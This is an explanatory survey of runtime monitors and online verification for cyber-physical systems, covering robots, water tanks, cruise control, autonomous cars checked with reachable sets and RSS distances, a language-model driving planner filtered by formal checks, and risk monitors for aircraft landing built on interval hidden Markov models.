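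Tolerances can also hide a real fault. If the robot's speedometer can be wrong by 0.1 m/s in either direction, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 m/s. Full braking on a dry floor lowers the speed by 0.2 m/s per cycle, so any measured drop between 0 and 0.4 m/s fits the model. On the wet floor the speed drops by 0.1 m/s per cycle, and a monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one would accept every step until the robot hits the wall. The 2018 paper therefore uses monitors that infer information about the true state from how other quantities change over time.

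### From formula to running code

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for models from earlier studies. The table gives the number of steps in the original safety proof, the number of operators in the controller monitor's formula and the time that their faster method took to derive it:

| Model | Steps in safety proof | Operators in controller monitor | Time to derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
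| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |

A computer can evaluate a formula with 163 operators almost instantly. Model monitors were much larger, and an older version of the program produced formulas with 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit. The study lists no model monitor for the ground robot, so the robot in this example lacked the monitor that would detect a wet floor. Its equations for driving in curves have no solution of the kind the method needs, although the straight-line case above is easy to solve.

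The researchers ran their monitors only in a simulation of the water tank, with a check every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds, the controller chose an inflow that would have made the tank overflow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained some water. At 12 seconds, an extra inflow began that was not in the model. The controller monitor could not detect it because the command was acceptable, but the model monitor raised an alarm at the next check. The extra inflow was small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

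Rounding errors on a computer could make a condition in a correct formula appear true when it is just barely false, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value. As a result, the monitor raises an alarm in some borderline cases where the formula holds. A programmer could also make a mistake when turning the formula into code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *VeriPhy* by generating the executable program together with a proof that it matches the verified model. They used three theorem provers, partly to check one another, and tested the controller and monitors on off-the-shelf robot hardware. Their guarantee still depends on the physical surroundings behaving as modelled, which the monitors check.

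### When an alarm proves that an assumption is broken

*ModelPlex* proves that if the formula is true, the motion fits the model. The motion may also fit when the formula is false, because the derivation can replace a condition with a stricter one, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, looked at the opposite direction. Their example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from satellite positions. It assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that the latitude is between −90 and 90, and that the times never decrease. The monitor receives only the numbers that a standard library extracts from the raw input. The researchers therefore describe the library's effect as part of the monitor and check that the monitor accepts every input that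 satisfies the assumption. If it does, every alarm means the input has broken the assumption.

The check doesn't show that the monitor detects every broken assumption, as two versions of the program illustrate. One version reads number after number and ignores line breaks. If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, this version reads the altitude as the next time, and the monitor is likely to raise a series of alarms. The other version reads line by line and ignores the altitude, so its result stays correct. But if the line breaks disappear, it reads only the first position and calculates a wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding the number of positions at the end of the input so that the monitor can detect missing ones.

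An assumption can be broken without causing danger. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) had a simulated delivery robot monitor the speed of moving obstacles. The proof assumed a maximum speed of 0.2, and the robot went into a safe state when an obstacle moved at 0.25. They treat the excess speed as a violation of the safety specification, but an obstacle moving away from the robot can exceed the limit harmlessly.

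### When no state fits the readings

Most monitors report whether a specification holds, fails or is still undecided. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta give the monitor a model of the system as well as the specification, and add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for readings that are inconsistent with the model.

The example is a water heater. The temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100 degrees, and falls by 10 to 20 degrees per step while it is off, down to 0. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The specification is that the water eventually reaches 100 degrees whenever someone switches the heater on. Without a model, no monitor could report a violation, for the same reason as with the cleaning robot's doors. With the model, a monitor can report one if the temperature falls from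 20 to 10 degrees after the heater has been switched on, because only a fault can explain the fall.

The model can also help the monitor detect a violation early. If the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, it cannot get there in time, because the remaining three steps can add at most 60 degrees. The monitor can therefore report the violation three steps before the deadline.

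The method resembles the monitor that tracked every possible position of the taxiing aircraft. It keeps one set of states in which the specification can still come true and another in which it can still fail. After each reading, it calculates which states could follow and discards those that contradict the reading. If only one set still has a possible continuation, that set determines the verdict. If neither has one, the readings are out of model.

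This approach would also solve the problem with the robot's speedometer. Suppose the readings on the wet floor are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 m/s. The true speed at the first reading is between 2.0 and 2.2 m/s. After one cycle of normal braking it would be between 1.8 and 2.0, and the second reading rules out anything below 1.9. After another cycle, the third reading leaves only 1.8. One more cycle would bring the speed down to 1.6, but the last reading implies at least 1.7, so the monitor reports "out-of-model" after three cycles of braking, when the wall is half a metre away.

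The verdicts are only as reliable as the model. If someone runs a bath and cold water flows into the tank, the temperature may also fall from 20 to 10 degrees. This fits the model, so the monitor wrongly reports that the heater is broken. Only a larger drop, such as 30 degrees in one step, would be out of model. The calculations can also become too slow for a machine that needs an answer in milliseconds, because the formulas that describe the possible states can grow without limit. Cimatti and colleagues use faster checks where they can and need the full model checker at most twice per run.

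### Changing commands instead of stopping

A robot that brakes whenever a check fails may spend much of its time standing still. Runtime enforcement instead changes individual commands just enough to keep the system within its specification. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one. Earlier enforcers for systems that must respond at once could edit commands only at fixed clock ticks. This one also predicts the continuous motion between ticks and can act at any moment.

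In their example, a car with a faulty cruise control must stay more than 10 metres behind another car that drives at a constant 50 km/h. The follower starts 95 metres behind at 36 km/h, and the enforcer allows it to accelerate only when the gap is at least 100 metres. At 1 second, the controller orders the follower to accelerate, but the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres, and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another order to accelerate at 9 seconds, and at 10.67 seconds, with a gap of about 70 metres, it makes the follower slow down. Without the enforcer, the same commands would have brought the follower within 10 metres of the car ahead.

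*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar safety layer around controllers that use large AI models. The layer consists of a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switching mechanism.

An enforcer's predictions depend on its model, just as the robot's braking distance does. In the cruise control example, the front car in the model never changes speed. If the real car brakes at 8 m/s² just after a tick, the enforcer can't detect this until the next tick, a second later, when the gap is already 4 metres smaller than predicted.

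## Cars in traffic: predicting every permitted move of other road users

The enforcer in the cruise control example keeps its distance only if the car ahead never changes speed. At the other extreme, no controller can guarantee safety if other cars may do anything physically possible. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) chose an assumption between these two, namely that other road users may make any move that is both physically possible and legal. While driving, the autonomous car checks its plans against all of these moves several times a second.

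In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) proposed checking plans during the journey because every traffic situation is different, and they tried this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimated how many situations engineers would otherwise have to verify in advance. For ten other road users and five lanes, they counted 63 quantities, such as speeds, positions and lane widths. If each can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³ or about 10⁸² situations, more than the number of atoms in the universe. A car that checks only its current situation avoids nearly all of this work, but it has to finish each check within a fraction of a second.

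### Where everyone else could be

The check uses reachable sets, which contain all the states that a road user could be in at a given time. To compute a set, the program starts from the measured position and speed, including the possible measurement error, and applies a simple model whose acceleration can take any value up to a limit. Real cars can't move as freely, so the model is an over-approximation. It is also quick to calculate. The program then adds the vehicle's length and width to find the area the vehicle might occupy. According to TUM's press release *The accident preventers*, the program looks three to six seconds ahead.

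Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After three seconds, it could be anywhere from 6 metres behind its current position to 66 metres ahead of it. Two traffic rules halve this stretch of road, which the autonomous car has to avoid. If the other car may not reverse, it will be at least 6.3 metres ahead, which is where it would stop under full braking. If it also keeps to a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), it will be at most 40.7 metres ahead.

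Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, lists the assumptions behind the predictions. Most of them come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted:

| Road users | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and bicycles | acceleration stays within a limit | physics |
| | no reversing in a lane | Vienna Convention |
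| | no accelerating beyond the speed limit, multiplied by a factor that allows for some speeding | Vienna Convention |
| | no leaving the road, and no changing to a lane with oncoming traffic | Vienna Convention |
| | a safe distance when following the autonomous car or pulling in ahead of it | Vienna Convention |
| | no endangering the autonomous car while it overtakes, for example by accelerating | Vienna Convention |
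| Pedestrians | acceleration and speed stay within limits | physics, ISO standard |
| | when walking along the road, no straying beyond a narrow strip at its edge | Vienna Convention |
| | crossing only at roughly a right angle | Vienna Convention |

The list of traffic rules doesn't have to be complete. If engineers leave out the rule about red lights, for example, the prediction includes cars that run them. The autonomous car is then more cautious than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Adding a rule shrinks the predicted areas, but makes the guarantee depend on other people obeying that rule.

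Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use the term "legal safety" for the guarantee that an autonomous car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A legally safe car can still be in an accident. For example, a driver who follows it too closely may run into it when it makes an emergency stop.

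### A way out at every moment

The further ahead the program looks, the larger the predicted areas become, until they can block the whole road. A long plan would therefore rarely pass the check, and a program that only rejected unsafe plans would leave the car without one. Pek's method verifies only the beginning of the plan and adds a fail-safe path, which leads from there to a safe state. Each planning step works as follows:

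1. The car's usual motion planner proposes a path. This planner can be any program, including a neural network, and it may use a simple forecast, such as every car keeping its speed.
2. The safety program predicts the areas that other road users might occupy.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still reach safety, and accepts the path only up to there.
4. It plans a fail-safe path from that point. This path must avoid all the predicted areas and end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance.
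5. If it finds a fail-safe path in time, it stores both parts and the car drives the first one. If it doesn't, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous step.

Pek proves by induction that this keeps the car legally safe. The car starts in a safe state, for example parked, and its first fail-safe path is to stay there. Suppose that it has a valid fail-safe path at some later step. If the next check succeeds, the car gets a new path. If the check fails or the computer crashes, the car still has the old one, which remains valid because it avoids every place that other road users could legally reach after it was computed.

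In the example above, the first prediction places the car between 6.3 and 40.7 metres ahead after three seconds. If the car keeps driving at 10 m/s for one second, a new prediction for the same moment gives a range of 16.3 to 36.8 metres. The new range lies inside the old one, so a path that avoided the old range also avoids the new one. A path planned from a single forecast for each car has no such guarantee, because a driver who departs from the forecast may end up in it.

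The proof assumes that the autonomous car can follow its own path. Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore also compute the autonomous car's reachable set, allowing for sensor noise and steering errors up to a stated size. This set must not overlap with the sets for other road users at any time. If the road is more slippery than the model allows, the fail-safe path may not work.

Road users that the sensors can't detect are another problem. In a test in city traffic, Pek had the program add imaginary road users at the edges of the area that the sensors cover, 150 metres ahead and 100 metres to the side, so that the car would allow for someone entering from there. Engineers could account for the child behind the parked van in the same way, by adding an imaginary road user at the edge of the hidden space, but the car would then have to slow down for every parked van.

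The time needed to check a path varies with the number of road users nearby. The method in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a coarse model that quickly gives a cautious answer, then refines the model while time remains. If refinement stops early, the car may reject a safe path, but it won't accept an unsafe one.

### When someone breaks a rule

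At first, the program assumes that all road users obey every rule in the table. If one of them breaks a rule, the program drops that rule from the prediction for that road user only. For example, if a driver exceeds the speed limit by more than the model allows, the program no longer assumes a maximum speed for that car. With acceleration of up to 8 m/s², this adds as much as 36 metres to the car's predicted range after three seconds. The other cars keep their smaller ranges, so one reckless driver doesn't force the autonomous car to stop when everyone else is obeying the rules.

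The proof does not cover the moment when a driver breaks the rule. The stored fail-safe path avoids only the places the driver could legally reach. Once the driver breaks the rule, the range of places they could reach grows and may overlap with that path, and there may be no other safe path left. For instance, if an oncoming car crosses into the autonomous car's lane, the program detects this only when the oncoming car is already there. Pek says that the autonomous car should then try to reduce the harm, and points out that its engineers could prove that the other driver had broken the rules.

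The car has more time to respond if the prediction drops a traffic rule before anyone breaks it. In one of Pek's tests, based on a recording of real traffic, a pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at a phone and then steps into the road. From the start, Pek left out the rule against crossing in front of cars, so the prediction included the crossing while the pedestrian was still on the pavement. The fail-safe path stopped short of the pedestrian. The program couldn't verify a later plan, which would have led to a collision, so the car slowed down along the fail-safe path.

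Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to drop a rule in advance. The guarantee would then depend on that program recognising inattentive people, and nobody has proved that it will. Dropping the rule for every pedestrian would remove the need for that proof, but the car would have to slow down for anyone near the kerb.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, left formal traffic rules out of part of their evaluation because earlier studies had found that many of the drivers in the kind of recordings they used broke those rules. The speeding factor in Pek's table is one way to allow for such violations. A larger factor covers more drivers but also makes the predicted areas larger.

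### Tests on a track and in city traffic

Pek tested the method with a BMW 7 Series in 127 runs on a closed track near Munich in August 2018. The stationary obstacles were foam cars and dummies, and the moving ones were simulated. For some of the runs, Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and swerved at random. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. After 7 seconds the fail-safe path took over, and the car stopped directly in front of the obstacle. In another run at a higher speed, the program calculated that it was too late to brake but that the car could still swerve, and the fail-safe path led into the next lane.

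For the 2020 article, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car drove only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. Pek's thesis describes three recorded situations in detail: an inattentive pedestrian, a left turn at a junction and a lane change in dense traffic.

The lane change shows how a fail-safe path can let a car drive less cautiously. A car was approaching from behind in the left lane, and its driver might have accelerated before the autonomous car had moved over. A program that required a complete, verified lane change in advance would not have started. Pek's program started because the driver behind in the right lane had to keep a safe distance, so the autonomous car could return to that lane. At the next check, 0.6 seconds later, the gap was still large enough, and the autonomous car completed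 the lane change without using a fail-safe path.

Pek tested three planners in the left-turn and pedestrian scenarios. With the planner that ignored other road users, the car used fail-safe paths much more often. At the junction, it braked at up to 6 m/s² and stood still for less than two seconds before turning safely. In the pedestrian scenario, it kept switching between the planner's path and the fail-safe path, yet its average speed was slightly higher than with a planner that took the pedestrian into account (6.36 m/s versus 6.09 m/s). However, recorded road users can't react to the autonomous car, so these tests don't show how a driver behind would cope with such abrupt braking.

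To find out how often the program would intervene, Pek recorded four manual drives on a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich, in afternoon commuter traffic. The program then checked what would happen if the driver held the steering and pedals still for six seconds. On the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, it made 6,157 checks, of which 6,056 (98.4%) succeeded. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and planning a fail-safe path took 16.1.

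The other 101 checks failed, an average of one every 12 or 13 seconds. If each failure made the car brake, it would brake often. But the test itself may have caused some of these failures. A driver about to brake for a queue would fail the check because the program assumes that the driver won't brake, whereas a planner that looks ahead would include the braking in its plan.

Pek also asked 31 people to compare a cruise control system with and without the safety program, in five dangerous motorway situations in a driving simulator. They felt significantly safer with the program in four of the five and found it significantly more comfortable in three. The safety program received information about cars cutting in and the ordinary system didn't, so part of the improvement may come from that information and not from the verification.

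### How far behind to stay

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns similar assumptions into a few formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS assumes limits on what other road users will reasonably do and specifies how the autonomous car must respond. Its best-known result is the minimum distance the car must keep from the one in front.

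In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the follower is accelerating. The follower keeps accelerating for its response time ρ and then brakes. Let *v* be its speed, *a* its acceleration and *b* the braking that it will at least achieve. Let *v*_f be the speed of the front car and *b*_f the hardest braking that it might use. The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus that of the front car:

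*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f)

If this is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 1 second to respond when the front car brakes, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 21 metres before responding, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 metres to stop, a total of 81.5 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. Comparing the stopping points is enough here because the follower is faster from the moment the front car brakes, so the gap is smallest when the follower stops.

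As long as the gap is at least *d*, the car may follow any plan from its planner. When the gap falls below *d*, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is large enough again. As in the argument for fail-safe paths, the car always has a response that is safe for every behaviour within the limits.

Engineers can reduce the distance by changing the assumptions, but the changes don't all have the same effect on the guarantee:

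| Change to the example | Safe distance | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5 m | covers braking ahead at up to 8 m/s² |
| front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 m | no longer covers harder braking ahead |
| front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 61.5 m | also covers braking between 8 and 10 m/s² |
| follower responds in 0.5 s | 40.4 m | same braking ahead, but the follower must respond faster |
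| follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | same braking ahead, but the follower needs a road with enough grip |
| follower doesn't accelerate during its response | 45 m | holds only if the follower stops accelerating at once |

Lin and colleagues use the last kind of formula, which has no term for acceleration during the response. The table suggests that improving the autonomous car is a better way to shorten the gap than assuming that other drivers brake gently. Halving the response time shortens the gap by 16 metres, and the guarantee still covers every move by the front car that it covered before.

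If the engineers assume that the front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most and it actually brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that brakes at 4 m/s² as planned would hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). The follower could avoid the collision by braking at about 4.7 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road. A wrong assumption therefore doesn't have to lead to an accident, but avoiding one now depends on spare braking capacity that isn't part of the proof.

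RSS also limits how abruptly a neighbour may move sideways, an assumption missing from Seshia's lane-change example. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the quantities for which developers have to assume such limits, including the braking of a car ahead, the sideways movement of a neighbour and the response time of other drivers. The standard doesn't prescribe the numbers. One company can assume braking at up to 6 m/s² and another at up to 8, and both can comply, although the first company's guarantees don't cover drivers who brake harder than 6 m/s².

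### Learning how another driver behaves

At 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 metres is 2.8 seconds. Pek gives the legal minimum in Germany as about 2 seconds, or 40 metres at this speed. In heavy traffic, other drivers would probably pull into the larger gap, and the autonomous car would have to drop back each time. The same objection applies to planners that use reachable sets, since the sets include manoeuvres that most drivers never attempt.

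In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present a program that learns each driver's limits during the drive. It records how strongly the driver has accelerated, braked and moved sideways so far, and fits the smallest possible ellipse around these values. It then computes the driver's reachable set, assuming the driver will stay within the ellipse. When a new value falls outside the ellipse, the program enlarges the ellipse to include it.

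The planner computes two paths together. One is efficient and relies on the forecast that other cars keep their speed, while the other is a backup that avoids the learned reachable sets. Both are the same for the first 0.4 seconds, so the car can still choose between them at the next planning step. Yang and colleagues compared this planner with two variants in simulations based on recorded motorway traffic:

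| Assumption about other drivers | Runs with a collision | Average speed | Smallest distance to another car |
|---|---|---|---|
| they keep their speed | 27.3% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| they accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| they stay within the learned limits | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The car drove 23% faster with the learned limits than with the fixed limit of 3 m/s², and it had no collisions. But the collision rates in the study are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests only 11 runs or a small multiple of that. With no collisions in 11 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Drivers can also brake more than twice as hard as the fixed limit in an emergency, so that limit is not a real worst case.

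Yang and colleagues state that the guarantee is conditional on the learned limits, so it no longer holds if a limit is wrong. Their proof for normal driving also requires that the program doesn't have to enlarge any ellipse for at least one planning horizon, which is 4 seconds in the simulations. But the program enlarges an ellipse exactly when a driver has just exceeded the limit. In the simulations, the initial limit for accelerating and braking was 0.2 m/s². Over 4 seconds, braking at this rate puts a car 1.6 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed, while braking at 3 m/s² puts it 24 metres behind. A driver who has been calm so far and then brakes hard can therefore be far outside the predicted area before the program has adjusted the limit.

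The researchers note that engineers can start with an ellipse that includes the worst case, so that the guarantee covers it. But the ellipse never shrinks, so the car would then be as slow as before. The gain in speed comes entirely from starting with limits that are too narrow. Pek's program also only makes its assumptions more cautious, but it starts by allowing for every legal move, so its guarantee can fail only if another driver breaks a rule.

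### Looking in one direction only

A reachable set is also slow to compute when engineers are unsure of the equations, for example because they don't know exactly how strongly another car responds to its steering. The set then has to cover every possible version of the model. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) saves time by computing only how far the other vehicle can get in one direction, such as towards the autonomous vehicle.

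Their program looks for the version of the model in which the vehicle gets furthest in that direction. It first chooses the equations for how the vehicle moves by itself, then those for how it responds to steering and acceleration, where trying only the extreme values is provably enough. Computing the reachable set for this one version took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 for the full set. In a simulation with two small vehicles nearby and a new plan every 0.4 seconds, only the faster method could keep up.

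Making the two choices one after the other doesn't always find the version that gets furthest. In the directions the researchers list, the resulting set was up to 4.8% shorter than the full one, or about 9 centimetres at most. The planner in their simulation added a margin of 28 centimetres, which would have covered this difference. But the set can be much smaller than the full one in other directions, and the direction that matters changes during the 1.65-second prediction because the autonomous vehicle travels about 1.7 metres in that time.

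Das and Ornik acknowledge that their set doesn't enclose all possible movements. The prediction therefore gives no guarantee even if every limit is correct, and a wrong limit makes it worse. In the simulation, the program assumed that the other driver's acceleration would stay within 0.48 m/s² of its current value, which excludes sudden braking. The method could help a planner find good paths quickly, but if a proof is required, the car would still have to check those paths against the full set of possible movements.

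### Checking a language model's decisions

Reachable sets have a clearer benefit when a learned program makes the driving decisions. In one of Pek's simulations, a program that had learned by trial and error to change lanes on a busy three-lane motorway collided in 9 of 10 test scenarios. When it could choose only actions that the safety check had approved, it had no collisions and averaged 17.3 m/s, not far below its target of 19.5 m/s.

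SANDRA applies this idea to a language model. Lin and colleagues describe the traffic situation to the model in words and ask for a ranked list of actions, each combining a speed change with a lane choice. Their program translates each action into a temporal logic formula. "Accelerate and stay in lane", for example, means that the acceleration is always above a threshold and the car is always in its current lane. The program then computes which states the autonomous car can reach if it satisfies the formula and avoids the places where others might be. If no such state remains at some point in the planning period, the program rejects the action and tries the next. If it rejects them all, the car follows a fail-safe path.

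In one test, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s, and the user had told the language model GPT-4o to "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The program rejected this because a car in front would have left no free space after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second choice, changing lanes at a steady speed, but accepted the third, slowing down and staying in lane. When the researchers added formal traffic rules, the third choice failed too. The car was already too close to the one in front to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a reason. The fail-safe path then brought the car to a stop.

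In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of the model's first three choices was safe 99.8% of the time on average, when checked against what the other road users actually did. This shows that the model usually suggests something workable, but not that its choices would be safe against everything the others could have done.

The guarantee holds whatever mistake the language model makes, because the model doesn't influence the predictions or the fail-safe path. However, the set that Lin and colleagues compute for the check may be larger than the true one. For other road users this is safe, since the car avoids more space than it has to. But the set for the autonomous car may contain states that it can't reach, so an action can pass the check even if there is no safe way to carry it out. The guarantee still holds in that case, because the fail-safe path is one that the car can actually drive.

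SANDRA also separates the two kinds of prediction that Yang and colleagues' planner combines with learned limits. It uses the most likely behaviour of other drivers to check traffic rules, and their reachable sets to rule out collisions. A wrong forecast of likely behaviour can make the car break a rule about distance, but the reachable sets still protect it from a collision. The sets allow other cars to accelerate or brake at up to 12 m/s², a limit drivers are unlikely to exceed because an ordinary car cannot reach it. If another driver breaks a traffic rule that the sets rely on, the guarantee fails in the same way as Pek's.

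## An aircraft landing on a busy runway: when the probabilities are uncertain

A reachable set includes every permitted move, however unlikely. A car can plan for all of them because it can slow down and check again a moment later. An aircraft on its final approach has to land or abort, and a maintenance vehicle waiting beside the runway could drive onto it at any time. If the autopilot aborted whenever a crossing was possible, the aircraft could never land while a vehicle was waiting, so the decision has to depend on how likely a crossing is.

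Skurka, Junges and colleagues developed a monitor for this kind of decision in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026). An autonomous aircraft watches the ground traffic with cameras, and its specification requires it to always keep a minimum distance from the vehicles. The monitor estimates the risk, which is the probability of violating the specification within a fixed number of steps, and raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. The fallback is to abort the landing.

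*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) had already calculated such risks for a landing aircraft, but it required engineers to supply a model with exact probabilities and left learned models to future work. The 2026 study learns the model from simulations and gives each probability a range.

### Positions the monitor can't see

A hidden Markov model describes a state that changes at each step and that nobody observes directly. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each state also produces an observation, again with fixed probabilities. On the runway, the state is the true positions of the aircraft and the vehicle, and the observation is the vehicle position that the camera system reports.

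In an example from Junges and colleagues, a vehicle starts on the right of the runway. In one step it stays there or moves to the middle, with probability 1/2 each. The camera system then reports "middle", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The joint probability of the position and the report is 3/8 for the middle and 1/6 for the right, so the vehicle is in the middle with probability 9/13, or 69%. If the next report is "left", that probability falls to about 0.0001, because the aircraft is closer by then and the camera more accurate.

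This updating is called filtering. The monitor then estimates the risk by averaging the risk in each state, weighted by that state's probability. If the model's probabilities are exact, no other estimate based on the same observations has a smaller mean squared error, so Skurka and colleagues call this the ideal monitor. It can still be wrong about a particular landing, because the reports don't determine where the vehicle is.

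### A range for every probability

An interval hidden Markov model gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and represents every hidden Markov model within these bounds. It over-approximates the real system if the true model is one of those represented. The monitor reports the highest risk under any of these models.

Suppose that a vehicle crosses during the landing with probability *p*, and that engineers know only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The camera system reports "near runway" with probability 0.9 if the vehicle crosses and 0.3 if it doesn't. After this report, the risk of a crossing is

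0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

Given this report, the probability that a vehicle crosses is 0.25 for *p* = 0.1 and 0.56 for *p* = 0.3. A point-estimate monitor that uses *p* = 0.2 gets 0.43. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, only the interval monitor aborts the landing. If *p* is 0.3, a vehicle crosses in 56% of the landings with this report, and the point-estimate monitor lets all of them continue. If *p* is 0.1, three out of four of the interval monitor's alarms are false.

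The two monitors disagree only in borderline cases. A second "near runway" report with an independent error moves the risk range to between 0.5 and 0.79 and the point estimate to 0.69, so both raise an alarm. If the second report is "clear" instead, the top of the range is only 0.16.

With more than two outcomes, the monitor finds the highest risk by starting from the lower bounds and giving the remaining probability to the riskiest outcomes first. It can't always use the upper bound for every dangerous outcome, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a waiting vehicle stays put with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, edges forward with one between 0.1 and 0.4, and crosses with one between 0.1 and 0.3. The risks from these positions are 0, 0.4 and 1. The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. Crossing gets 0.2 of that, which brings it to its maximum of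 0.3, and edging forward gets the other 0.1, which brings it to 0.2. The highest risk is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38.

The same calculation works for interval Markov decision processes, where a controller also chooses an action at each step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game between the controller and an opponent called "nature", which picks the probabilities. Intervals are one kind of convex uncertainty, where any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Another kind limits the total deviation from an estimated distribution.

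For convex sets of probabilities, a program can find the worst case in polynomial time if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. If they are linked, for example because the same wind affects the vehicle everywhere, the problem is NP-hard in general. Engineers can ignore such links and use separate intervals. This is safe because it only adds models to the set, but it makes the monitor more pessimistic because some of the added models have a strong wind in one place and calm air a few metres away.

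### Calculating the highest risk in time

Filtering becomes difficult once the model leaves choices open, because each choice leads to a different distribution over the hidden states. Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2*n* + 1 states in which a monitor has to track 2^*n* distributions. With 41 states, that is more than a million. Dropping small probabilities isn't safe either, because a later observation can rule out everything else. They therefore turned the problem into one that a model checker can solve in polynomial time, and Skurka and colleagues adapted their method to intervals:

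1. For each hidden state, the program calculates the highest probability of a violation within the chosen number of steps.
2. It makes a separate copy of every state for each observation so far, so that the model has one layer per observation.
3. From each state in the last layer, it adds a transition to "violation" with the probability from step 1, and one to "safe" with the remaining probability.
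4. It sends every run that doesn't match the observations back to the start.
5. It treats the ranges as choices, which gives a Markov decision process, and calculates the highest probability of reaching "violation".

Step 4 replaces the division in the formula above. With *p* = 0.3, the vehicle crosses and the report matches in 27% of runs. In another 21%, the report matches but the vehicle doesn't cross. The remaining 52% start again, so 27/48, or 56%, of runs eventually end with the vehicle crossing.

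The layers make the monitor slightly more cautious than its definition requires. Skurka and colleagues define the risk as the maximum over models whose probabilities stay fixed, but separate copies allow a different value in each layer. Suppose that a waiting vehicle starts to cross with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in every step. The probability that it starts in exactly the second step is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if the value is fixed, but can reach 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if the value can change between steps. The calculated risk can be higher than the defined one but never lower, and it also covers drivers who become more likely to cross as they grow impatient.

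The memory needed grows with every observation, whereas Seshia's ideal is a monitor whose needs don't grow. In the 2021 tests, the largest landing model had 41,820 states. The program took 0.14 seconds on average to process the 100th observation, but only 11 of 50 runs reached the 500th within the limit of one second per observation. With a faster solver, all 50 did. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, instead learn an automaton in advance and verify it against the model. The automaton needs only its current state and the next observation, but their method also requires a known model.

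### When the monitor can't understate the risk

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor. They prove that the interval monitor is cautious if the intervals allow the true model. The proof takes one line, since the highest of several values can't be lower than any of them.

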